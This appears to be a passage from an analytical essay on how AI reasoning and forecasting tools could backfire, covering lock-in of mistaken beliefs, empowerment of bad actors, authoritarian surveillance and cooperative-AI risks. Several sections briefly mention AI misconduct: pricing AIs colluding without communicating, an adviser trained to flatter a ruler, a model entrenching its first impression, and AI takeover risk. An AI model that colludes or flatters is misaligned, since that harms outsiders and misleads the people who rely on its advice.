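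False confidence about safety is probably easier to catch than false confidence about a rival's progress. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. Evaluators could similarly build known faults into test models and check whether every judge misses the same ones. Nobody learns the right answer about a rival's progress until the rival succeeds or fails, and governments may have acted long before then. As a partial check, a government could have its analysts estimate a domestic laboratory's progress from public evidence alone, then ask the laboratory how close they came.

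## How a mistaken consensus could become permanent

A wrong consensus normally weakens as people find evidence against it. Suppose regulators believe that a safety test catches 90% of dangerous faults when it catches only 80%. If each round of new evidence removes 20% of the remaining error, this 10-point error halves in about 3 rounds, but if each round removes only 2%, halving it takes about 34 rounds.

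An error is permanent in practice if it lasts until the important decisions have been made. After ten rounds, the error of 10 percentage points has fallen to 1.1 points in the first case but only to 8.2 in the second. If regulators must decide whether to approve the most dangerous systems within those ten rounds, the error in the second case will affect nearly every decision that matters.

A good tool could cause this slowdown. Suppose an AI adviser immediately halves the regulators' error to 5 points, but the regulators rely on it so heavily that nine-tenths of independent checking stops, and *k* falls from 0.2 to 0.02. They are more accurate than they would have been without the adviser for three rounds, but less accurate from the fourth round on. After ten rounds, their error is 4.1 points instead of 1.1.

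### How an error feeds itself

An ordinary error could become permanent if people rely on AI answers, developers train new models on what those people write, and fewer people investigate for themselves. If an AI system wrongly gives 90% as the share of faults a safety test catches, journalists and officials may repeat the figure. The next model then learns it from their articles and gives the same figure, which hundreds of sources now seem to support. The company Graphite studied online articles and reports that AI now produces as many new ones as people do, and that AI answers often cite AI-written pages.

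Language models can mistake this repetition for evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models chains of reports that added nothing to an original observation. Eight such reports shifted the models' answers, on average, by about as much as a move from 50% to 74%. Training that penalised the models for reacting to repeats cut this shift to 2 or 3 points. But the researchers told the models where each report came from, which is often hard to find out on the internet.

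People may also stop producing the evidence that would correct the error. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI system supplies a good answer at once, the doctor can sensibly skip that work, and the patient is no worse off, but other doctors learn nothing from the case.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem. If people sharply cut their own effort when advice improves, and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge can eventually disappear. So people may be best off in the long run with moderately accurate advice. But better ways of pooling people's discoveries always help in the model. This suggests that a tool that collects doctors' findings is safer than one that only tells each doctor what to do.

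As early evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline doesn't prove programmers collectively know less, since many of the missing questions may have been routine. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes mounting evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike, but treats as speculation the claim that people contribute less to shared knowledge. Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the collapse model contains only identical generations that never overlap. Older people who kept investigating and taught the young could change the result.

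### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how a group could become certain of something false even while everyone keeps collecting good evidence, unlike in the collapse model, where people stop collecting evidence.

In their model, many users repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with random errors. An AI system combines the users' current beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines that report with their own measurements. The users' mistake is to treat the report as independent, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI system gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's. The group settles on a false value if:

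(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Otherwise it converges on the truth. The expression on the left is the factor by which confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the AI system to the users and back. If the factor is 0.9, recycled confidence fades, but if it is 1.1, confidence grows by 10% per trip and is about 117 times as large after 50 trips. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with this growth, and what everyone ends up believing depends on luck in the early rounds.

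With 100 users, lock-in requires only that both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends on the AI system becoming more confident as more users agree. If the system instead averaged their beliefs, giving each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the left side would equal λ₂, so lock-in would occur only if users gave the system's confidence more weight than their own.

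The users in the basic model also never ask why the consensus differs from their own measurements, even though after a thousand rounds each user's measurements would average out very close to the truth. Real people do revise their trust, though slowly. In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI system succeed or fail changed their view of its accuracy by only about half as much as the rules of probability required.

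Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a member of the public. Another copy played an expert whose opinions actually came from the group. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one extreme. But *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people who read the same online comments. The models changed their positions more often than people did, though by less each time. The simulated public also never received new evidence, so the simulations don't show whether the consensus would survive contrary evidence.

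In the third part of the paper, Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in about 838,000 real conversations with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from users and then narrow users' thinking, variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer data arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates they could test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

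Even a clear fall in variety would not prove that people were converging on something false, because views also become less varied when a group learns the truth. People may also use new versions differently for reasons unrelated to recycled beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments with people. For now, their model shows that lock-in is possible, and the chat data give a modest reason to look for it.

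### How quickly AI should learn from its users

Values can get stuck in a similar way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a scenario in which everyone has an AI assistant with its own record of what they care about. The record is always somewhat out of date, and the assistant's advice pulls its user back towards it, even as changing conditions make new values more suitable.

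If conditions change steadily, the model's equations imply that people's values lag behind conditions by (1 + α/λ)/*w* years. Here *w* is the share of the gap that people would close each year by themselves, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how fast it updates its record. If *w* is 0.2, people are 5 years behind without an assistant and 20 years behind with one when α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1. Raising λ to 0.6 cuts the delay to 7.5 years. People may not notice the delay, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

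Fast updating helps in that model, but it can do harm when a whole society shares one system. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people start with one piece of evidence each, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their neighbours and an AI system that learns from everyone. If the system retrains very quickly, it mirrors current opinion, which already gives too much weight to large, close-knit groups. No single way of weighting its training data then improves the final consensus in all the social networks considered, but some ways do if retraining is slow enough.

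Using a separate system for each topic, trained on people who know about that topic, improves learning even if the systems update quickly. Replacing them with one global system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic. A shared adviser should therefore be slow to absorb opinions it has helped to form, though a personal assistant may need to keep up with its user.

### Fewer experiments and fewer eccentrics

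Lock-in can happen without a training loop. In Drescher's forum thread, rorty worried that better access to best practice would leave fewer people trying anything unusual. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 5% chance of trying a new method in any year, and one trial in ten succeeds. Best practice then improves about once every two years. If an excellent advisory tool cuts each hospital's chance of trying a new method to 1%, best practice improves only about once a decade, even though every hospital had good reason to follow the advice.

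Science may already show something similar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI increased individual researchers' output and citations three to five times while the range of topics scientists studied shrank. But AI isn't responsible for all growing similarity. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could identify academics' native languages from their English. Its score fell by 10 to 12 points over time, mostly before chatbots, around when machine translation improved in 2016.

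Drescher also worried about averaging, which removes unusually right opinions along with unusually wrong ones. Suppose ten funders consider a strange idea for controlling AI. Nine give it a 2% chance of working and one gives it 50%. Their average, 6.8%, may well be the best estimate. But suppose each funder requires at least a 20% chance. If they decide separately, the one who gave it 50% will pay for a test, but if they all follow the average, nobody will.

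Drescher suggested that people who are unusually right might do more good than people who are unusually wrong do harm, partly because laws limit the harm. That seems plausible for small research grants, but much less so for a laboratory that is unusually confident its dangerous system is safe. People could therefore rely on pooled judgement when deciding whether to run such a system, and still let individuals back unpopular ideas that are cheap and safe to test.

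Another participant feared that a society with better tools for coordination could suppress moral change, such as the extension of moral concern to new groups. Drescher replied that the aim was more accurate decisions, but accepted that better coordination was a likely side effect. Accurate forecasts could also help suppress moral change, even without a ruler deliberately controlling what people believe. Suppose most people sincerely oppose legal protection for AI systems, and a reliable forecaster predicts that their grandchildren will favour it. The majority might write its view into the constitution while it still has the votes.

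### Why early methods may last

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that both good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves. People who reason well can recognise better tools and sources, which help them reason better still. Forethought sees the Scientific Revolution as an example of this. People who reason badly may reject what would help them, as when cults make members cut off sceptical relatives. Forethought also warns that an early but flawed AI tool could win so much trust that better ones struggle to replace it.

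Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that people who sincerely hold a belief expect a good new method to support it, so they may welcome the method before they know its results. They may oppose it if they first learn that it contradicts their belief. For example, a government that is sure its AI policy is sound might agree to an independent AI review, but refuse the same review after a leaked draft calls the policy reckless.

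Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but less solid than the case that AI will greatly affect how people reason. People are most likely to accept a method before anyone knows what it will conclude, but that is also when they know least about how well it works. Governments could reduce the risk by committing to a procedure for choosing a forecaster instead of to a particular product. For example, they might agree to consult whichever forecaster has the best record on resolved questions, and to review that rule every two years.

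### What could still correct the mistake

In the past, anyone who wanted to keep distorting a society's beliefs needed many willing helpers, and people who lost trust in one source had time to find other ways to check claims. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both protections by replacing the helpers and by changing what people read faster than they can adapt. But cheap AI labour could also help people check claims. In a later article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought predicts that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly.

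When people depend heavily on AI, competition between models is probably the weakest safeguard against a mistaken consensus. Leading models already share many of their mistakes, and models that learn from one another's output may become even more alike. Finnveden suggests that groups with different political affiliations could train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the systems reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems also learned from different sources.

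Resolved forecasts are more robust, because their outcomes usually don't depend on what AI systems have written. If a widely trusted model predicts that a bill will pass and it fails, the forecast was wrong, however often it was repeated. But this safeguard works only when the outcome is known in time. Nobody can score a forecast that a safety method will work on far more capable systems until those systems exist.

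*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a partial check on a model's reasoning when the right answer is unknown. A sound reasoner should not be able to predict which way further thought will move its estimate. If a model regularly starts at 70% and becomes more confident the longer it reasons, it is entrenching its first impression. Evaluators can test for this pattern, but a model could pass and still be wrong.

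Dissenters need an incentive to investigate a consensus. Suppose an investigation costs 1 unit, has a 10% chance of exposing an error, and earns a prize of 20 if it succeeds. The expected reward is 2, which exceeds the cost. But if the prize comes only after 30 years and the dissenter discounts the future by 5% a year, the expected reward is worth less than 0.5 today, and the investigation is no longer worth doing. Heavy dependence on AI might make dissent more profitable, since fewer people would be competing to find each mistake, but it could also leave fewer people with the skills to find one.

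When a question will take a long time to settle, funders could pay dissenters for finding flaws that others can verify immediately. A dissenter might trace a widely quoted figure through hundreds of articles and show that they all depend on one AI answer. Regulators would then know how little evidence they had for the figure, though it could still be correct.

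## How reasoning tools could strengthen the wrong actors

Even a reasoning tool that spread no errors could do harm if it mostly helped people with bad aims. A general planning a coup and a journalist trying to expose it would both want to know how the army will react. Drescher worries that unscrupulous people might even gain more than others from the same tool, because they have more methods to choose from.

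### Do people without scruples gain more?

Two of the premises are sound. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, and Good's theorem holds whatever the decision-maker wants. Having more options also can't make someone's best option worse, at least if nobody else reacts. But these premises imply only that an unscrupulous person does at least as well as an honest one with the same information and goal, not that the tool helps the unscrupulous person more.

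Suppose a politician has a job worth 40 units and could attempt a coup, which would be worth 100 if the army stood aside and −100 if it resisted. If the two reactions are equally likely, the coup is worth 0 on average, so even an unscrupulous politician keeps the job. With a perfect forecast of the army's reaction, the unscrupulous politician would attempt the coup only when it would succeed, keep the job otherwise, and average 70. An honest politician would gain nothing from the forecast.

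Suppose a firm wants a contract worth 100 and has to guess which of two designs the buyer prefers. An honest firm wins half the time, for an average of 50. A dishonest firm can pay a bribe of 20 and win every time, for 80. If a forecaster tells the firm which design to offer, either kind of firm can win without a bribe and get 100, so the honest one gains 50 and the dishonest one only 20. A tool favours unscrupulous people when uncertainty was all that held them back, but it favours honest people when others were using dishonesty to make up for a lack of knowledge.

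Drescher gave two reasons to be less worried. The law already blocks many bad goals, and collaborative tools work better with more people, any of whom might expose a plot. If each conspirator has a 5% chance of talking, a group of three has a 14% chance of exposure and a group of twenty has a 64% chance. This protection is weaker against someone who uses an AI forecaster, because they can get expert advice without recruiting experts. The company that runs the forecaster might notice and refuse to help, but a plotter could run a freely available model privately.

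Drescher also suggested that narcissistic leaders might reject a tool for open discussion because it threatened their authority, though some might use it to silence individual dissenters. A leader who consults an AI system alone faces no such threat. Developers could market their tools mainly to charities, research institutes and democratic governments, but Drescher expected this to shift the balance only a little, because other people would hear about the tools and those organisations have some malevolent members too.

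Another participant in the thread pointed out that people commit some of their worst violence in groups, believing they are doing good. If such a group learned to reason better about its methods but not about its cause, it might act more effectively against the people it hated.

### Who gets the tools first

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes three tools for what it calls strategic awareness: forecasts on demand, automated scenario planning, and automated analysis of what people in the news are really doing and why. It warns that these tools could empower "unsavoury actors" at least as much as society at large.

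Forethought names two kinds of misuse. One is private scheming, in which people use the tools to plan ways to benefit at everyone else's expense. The other depends on inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. If more of it keeps producing better foresight, the richest actors can buy the most and use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest, becoming richer still.

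Richer users may gain only a modest advantage in ordinary forecasting, since Afifi and colleagues' small, cheap model matched a leading one. They could gain more in scenario planning, because they can afford to simulate many more possible responses to a plan. Even a slight advantage can also matter a lot in a decisive contest.

Forethought thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. Suppose a minister wants to postpone an election and asks an AI system which week would provoke the fewest protests. If only the minister has the system, the announcement takes everyone by surprise. If journalists and opposition parties have it too, they can ask how likely a postponement is and prepare for one. Widely shared analysis also makes it harder to mislead the public, since people know others have seen the same facts.

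Forethought expects the main early users of reasoning tools to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. The public would benefit mostly through these organisations, for example by reading news articles based on their analysis. Organisations with private information would keep a big advantage, and people who expected automated scrutiny would have more reason to choose carefully what they revealed.

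Forethought's best guess is that the tools would still be good overall, but it calls this "a judgement call that's worth revisiting". That caution makes sense because nobody yet knows who will buy the tools or what they will cost. If security services became the main buyers and the best forecasts stayed expensive, the case for building the tools would be much weaker.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

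MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, offer a way to decide whom to help. They wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, and define three properties of an actor, which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole:

- Benevolence is how well the actor's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future.
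- Intelligence is any intellectual ability or factual belief that helps the actor make and carry out plans. A reasoning tool increases intelligence in this sense.
- Power is anything else that helps the actor carry out plans, such as money, political office or physical force.

"Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power" argues that making an actor more benevolent is almost always good. More intelligence may do harm if the actor's benevolence is below some threshold, and more power may do harm if its benevolence and intelligence together are too low. In the analogy used there, a leader has to guide a group across an island to a forest without falling into a pit of lava. If a kind leader has misread the map, better knowledge will turn the group round, while more food and stamina will only get it to the lava sooner. Intelligence is therefore considered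 safer to increase than power. But a leader who wanted the group to end up in the lava would be more dangerous with more of either intelligence or power.

An invented example shows where a threshold of benevolence might come from. A ruler facing unrest can grant reforms or arrest the opposition. Reforms are worth 70 units to the ruler and 50 to the public. Arrests harm the public by 100 units. They are worth 100 to the ruler if they succeed and nothing if they fail and bring the ruler down. The police don't know who the organisers are, so arrests would fail 40% of the time. That makes them worth only 60 to the ruler on average, so the ruler chooses reform.

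Then an AI system correctly identifies the organisers, and the chance of failure drops to 5%. Arrests are now worth 95 units to the ruler, so the ruler orders them. The ruler gains 25 units and the public loses 150, even though the system made no mistakes.

A kinder ruler would have used the same information differently. If the ruler values each unit of public welfare at *w* units of their own, reforms are worth 70 + 50*w* and arrests are worth 95 − 100*w*. The ruler still chooses reform if *w* is above one-sixth, which is the threshold for this tool. A tool that showed how to make reforms work better for everyone would be safe to give even to a ruler who placed no value on public welfare. MichaelA and JustinShovelain likewise note that the threshold depends on the kind of knowledge. It might be safe for an entirely self-interested authoritarian to learn which global problems matter most,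 but not how to do advanced biology.

Some people may have a negative *w*, meaning they value others' suffering. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) notes that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. In the example, a ruler with a *w* of −0.1 would choose arrests even without the AI system, and the system would make the arrests more likely to succeed.

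The framework gives a reason to combine two measures that Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists separately: using AI to improve decision-making and empowering responsible actors. But it is hard to decide who counts as responsible. The founders of several AI laboratories trusted themselves more than their rivals, and at least some of them must have been wrong.

### Would AI cure a ruler's ignorance?

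Authoritarian rulers could gain a lot from reasoning tools, because fear stops many people from telling them the truth. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) describes rulers who want objective information but can't get it, and whose flatterers may be neither loyal nor truthful. Their ignorance makes them govern badly, but it can also protect their opponents.

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn dictatorships' concentration of information and power into a decisive advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI could instead deepen a regime's illusions. Officials falsify figures that affect their careers, so a model trained on those figures would learn the falsehoods. Democracies have biased data too, but their critics are freer to expose the bias before it compounds.

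Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admits that these were claims about what was plausible, and describes a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Yang's abstract, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censors less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression. People who expect punishment avoid saying what they think, so the training data contains little of the speech the model is supposed to catch. Adding more data of the same kind barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly, so the openness of other countries helped to train a better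 censor.

Searching a whole population for dissidents is harder still. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It would probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the regime raised the threshold for suspicion, it would flag fewer innocents but miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this dilemma, partly because people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

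They may underestimate what cheap AI labour could do about the false alarms. AI agents might be able to investigate all 10,000 innocent suspects, which human analysts would struggle to do. If a second test were also 99% accurate and made independent errors, only about 100 of them would remain under suspicion, and a regime that rules by fear may not mind arresting that many innocent people. The second test would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first, as AI judges often do.

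Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI already helps regimes identify known people, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review. Some repression requires little prediction. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red, for which they only had to know who the depositors were. By preventing the protest, the officials may also have kept Beijing from learning how angry people were.

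A regime can also survive without good information. In Iran, AI-driven cameras failed to make women obey the dress code or prevent huge protests in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

Rulers have long looked for ways to learn the truth without letting the public learn it too. Farrell mentions secret opinion polls that only officials may read. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China uses the internet to monitor people while preventing them from using it to challenge the state. The modern equivalent would be a censored AI system for the public and an uncensored one for the leadership. China requires providers of generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, but its leaders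 could presumably order an exception.

An honest private AI adviser would probably inform a ruler better about some things than others. It could estimate a rival's military strength from satellite images and foreign news, which the ruler's own officials can't easily falsify. But it would know little about opinions that citizens never express. Its engineers might also train it to flatter the ruler because they fear being punished for its unwelcome answers.

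The rest of the world may not benefit from rulers staying ignorant. Accurate information might help a ruler suppress a movement before it could organise, but a ruler who overestimated his army might start a war he would lose. Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn in their subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous" by distorting their decisions. It therefore seems safer to give such a ruler accurate information about foreign armies than about his critics, although knowing more about foreign armies could also help him choose a good moment to attack.

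Censorship can also distort the tools people use elsewhere. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that language models trained on state-censored text are more likely to agree with the state. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper in *Nature* whose researchers described this influence as "laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text". The evidence didn't show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

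The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* found that the models it tested were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise five repressive governments as five permissive ones. The board doesn't know why, and carelessness by developers might explain much of it. A censoring state could gain influence through these refusals as more people came to rely on AI, although they are failures of accuracy and so not backfires in the strict sense.

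Democratic governments could misuse the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes authoritarian practices cheaper, extends their reach and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, though it doesn't originate them. Ball and Hackemann write in *Position* that methods for preventing harmful answers can also serve censors. A developer that can reliably stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon can probably also stop it from discussing a corruption scandal.

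### When better cooperation hurts outsiders

Tools that help people reach agreements can do harm even when everyone who uses them benefits. Suppose two AI laboratories have a system that makes their promises to each other credible. They could use it to agree on longer safety tests, or to fix prices and hide an alarming test result from regulators.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses several such dangers. Criminals already use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to trust one another, and firms that let AI set their prices may end up colluding without communicating. Skills that help people cooperate also help them make threats. Understanding what a rival wants makes it easier both to offer a good deal and to find the rival's weak points, and the ability to make binding promises also lets a state commit to carrying out threats.

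Developers can't simply remove the coercive part, because cooperation often depends on it. People trust contracts partly because courts punish those who break them. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to learn to cooperate within a group.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to be good for most people. One reason is that coercive skills partly cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains from cooperation add up. Suppose there are ten states, and a new tool lets each state that has it gain 5 units from better agreements with other users and take 3 units from every state without it. If all ten have the tool, none can exploit another and together they gain 50 units. If only one has it, that state has nobody to make better agreements with, but it can take a total of 27 units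 from the other nine.

The argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive threats, the paper relies on deterrence, and notes that the world hasn't suffered more destruction since leaders acquired nuclear weapons. That record is encouraging, but it includes the Cuban missile crisis, and deterrence would not protect against a weapon that let one side disarm the other in a first strike.

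The paper suggests looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Legal contracts may be one example, since every party has to agree to them, whereas a state can commit to a threat without anyone else's agreement. But contracts don't protect outsiders, because the members of a cartel can all agree to fix prices. Courts usually refuse to enforce such agreements, and an AI system that arranged deals between laboratories would need a similar rule against deals that harm outsiders.

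## General replies to the backfire arguments

Each way of backfiring has its own remedies, but people who favour better collective reasoning also have some general replies. The most ambitious is that most of the danger from AI comes from mistakes, so a tool that prevented many of them could make everyone much safer even if it had bad side effects.

### Disasters that almost nobody wants

In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden says he thinks the great majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the chance that it will. He therefore attributes most takeover risk to "unforced errors", and his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He makes a similar claim about human extinction, because he strongly suspects that the people who don't want it could stop the few who do.

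Hardly anyone wants these outcomes, but people who understood the danger might not prevent it. Finnveden himself worries about rivals who see the gap between winning and losing the race as comparable to the gap between losing it and an AI takeover. He expects a government that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop a race among its own companies. He is less sure about races between governments, but is fairly optimistic that they would stop if everyone involved put the chance at 20% or more.

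The earlier game about value and risk only partly supports him. In that game, knowing the danger could keep two states from starting a race for a prize of 100 but not for a prize of 200, and it couldn't guarantee that states already racing would stop.

Correcting most people's mistakes may also not be enough. Suppose five laboratories could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 50% chance of underestimating the danger. A tool that cut this to 20% would lower the chance that at least one does so from 97% to only 67%. A well-informed government could restrain that laboratory, so the argument depends heavily on who learns about the risk. The people most committed to a dangerous plan may also be the least likely to ask a forecaster about it.

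Errors still plausibly cause much of the danger. But Finnveden's figure is one person's judgement of how much safer the world would be if people's beliefs were well calibrated. No forecaster or public evaluation will make every powerful person well calibrated, so any real tool is likely to help much less.

### How much harm would cancel the gain

Suppose better reasoning removes a fraction *f* of the total risk by preventing errors, and its side effects then increase the remaining risk by a fraction *g*. The new risk is (1 − *f*)(1 + *g*) times the old one, so the tool makes the world more dangerous only if:

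*g* > *f*/(1 − *f*)

The table also applies this to a race. Without the tool, there is a 40% chance of a race. The chance of disaster is 35% if there is a race and 5% if there isn't, so the overall chance is 17%. The tool reduces both chances of disaster by the fraction *f*, but it also makes a race more likely. The last column shows how likely the race would have to become to bring the overall chance of disaster back to 17%.

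| Share of risk removed (*f*) | Increase in remaining risk that cancels the gain | Chance of a race that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 97% |
| 30% | 43% | 64% |
| 10% | 11% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 43% |

If a tool halved the risk, its side effects would cancel the gain only if they made a race almost certain. If it removed a tenth of the risk, raising the chance of a race by about six percentage points would cancel the gain. Christiano guesses in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent, which would leave a fairly wide margin for side effects. But suppose perfect calibration would halve the risk and a good tool moves people a tenth of the way to perfect calibration. If the benefit is proportional, the tool removes only 5% of the risk.

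A modest tool will probably have modest side effects, so a small *f* isn't a reason to reject it. When both effects are small, the tool helps as long as the percentage of risk it removes is larger than the percentage by which its side effects increase the remaining risk. The danger is greatest when news about AI's value spreads faster than news about its risk. For example, investors can act on an impressive test result the same day, while a regulator may take years to change its rules.

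Some side effects add a new risk instead of increasing the old one. In the example, cutting the 17% risk by a tenth lowers it by 1.7 percentage points. If the tool also made an equally terrible war 1.7 points more likely, the two effects would cancel out.

### Will AI's value become obvious anyway?

Another reply is that better reasoning can't do much harm by revealing AI's strategic value, because everyone will soon know about it anyway. Profits and working products already demonstrate that value, and governments and large companies are acting on it. A loss of control might come with much less warning, so on this view better reasoning would mostly add knowledge of that risk.

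But the risk may become obvious too. Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to become increasingly clear in the longer term, although he thought better understanding would still help people prepare and avoid large surprises. If leaders will eventually learn about both the value and the risk, a tool affects only how soon they learn about each.

Suppose that, without better tools, leaders would learn AI's value in two years and its risk in four. They might then race for two years without knowing the danger. If a tool revealed only the value a year sooner, that period would grow to three years. If it also revealed the risk two years sooner, the period would shrink to one. If it revealed both a year sooner, the period would still last two years but would start earlier, when AI systems might be less capable.

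Leaders can also know that AI is valuable without knowing the details that matter most. They can't learn from sales figures whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, or when a rival will finish a particular system. In Bas and Coe's model, news about when a rival will finish can determine whether a state attacks. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for publicity about AI's general importance, but much weaker for precise forecasts about military uses and rivals' progress.

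### Can people correct the side effects?

Better reasoning might help people notice the harm it causes. For example, a forecaster could estimate that publishing a report would raise from 10% to 30% the chance that a government cuts safety tests, and then look for a safer way to present the report. Finnveden also thinks good reasoning tends to reinforce itself, so an early improvement could make later mistakes easier to recognise, including mistakes about the tools themselves.

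But people can recognise a problem and still be unable to solve it. Safety agencies that discover they have been copying one another's verdicts can publish their test results without any of them losing by it. If two governments discover that they are racing because of a forecast, however, neither can safely stop alone. Shared knowledge is most useful when people want the same outcome, as in the earlier example of the two fire crews.

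There are practical obstacles too. Predicting the effects of a publication means answering a conditional question, and AI forecasters have less of a track record on those. A tool is also unlikely to reveal an error it shares with the people checking it. Finnveden adds that if AI systems make all the decisions that affect people's power, people will have less incentive to reason well themselves. If dangerous systems arrive only a year or two after useful reasoning tools, governments may not have time to change how they make decisions.

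Self-correction is therefore a good reply to worries about slow and reversible harms, such as depending too much on one AI adviser. It is a weaker reply to worries about races, and it doesn't help once a war or an AI takeover has happened.

### Why ignorance is not a safe default

Christiano argues that there is no default "safe" option, and that trying to limit public understanding of AI could easily have catastrophic consequences. This counts against treating not publishing as the cautious choice, as people who worry about backfires sometimes do. For example, if an evaluator hides a test result because it might encourage a rival, a regulator might approve a dangerous model without ever seeing that result.

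A rival can also learn from what goes unpublished. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies were already reporting on British work, so the missing articles were not the only clue.

Publishing and waiting still differ in one important way, which is that an evaluator can publish a result later but can't make rivals forget it once it is published. Even if both choices are equally uncertain, this is a reason to wait when waiting would do little harm and is likely to teach the evaluator something. It is a poor reason to withhold a warning about a model that goes on sale next week.

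Christiano also thought that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about risk, because otherwise the most optimistic person with access to a finding could decide for everyone. He believed most researchers who thought about AI safety supported sharing information about capabilities, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that most people in some relevant community opposed it. His position is compatible with consulting others and sometimes delaying, but not with assuming that silence is automatically safe.

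### The record of accurate information

According to Christiano, scientists strongly presume that more accurate information reduces risk unless there are strong arguments to the contrary. He agrees with them, and thinks this is also the prevailing view outside science, though held less firmly.

The record includes some impressive successes. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. But no country could gain an advantage over its rivals by destroying ozone, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals.

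Nuclear fission is a less reassuring precedent. In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep results about chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The paper was accurate, and it drew the attention of the government Szilard feared. But Germany never came close to building a bomb, and other scientists might soon have made the same discovery.

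News about AI can reveal a danger that everyone shares, as the discovery of ozone depletion did, or a weapon that one side could get first, as the discovery of nuclear fission did. Most of the cases in which better reasoning helped probably involved shared dangers or people deciding alone, so they are weaker evidence about races between rivals. The historical record may also be biased, because historians have little evidence of disasters that secrecy prevented.

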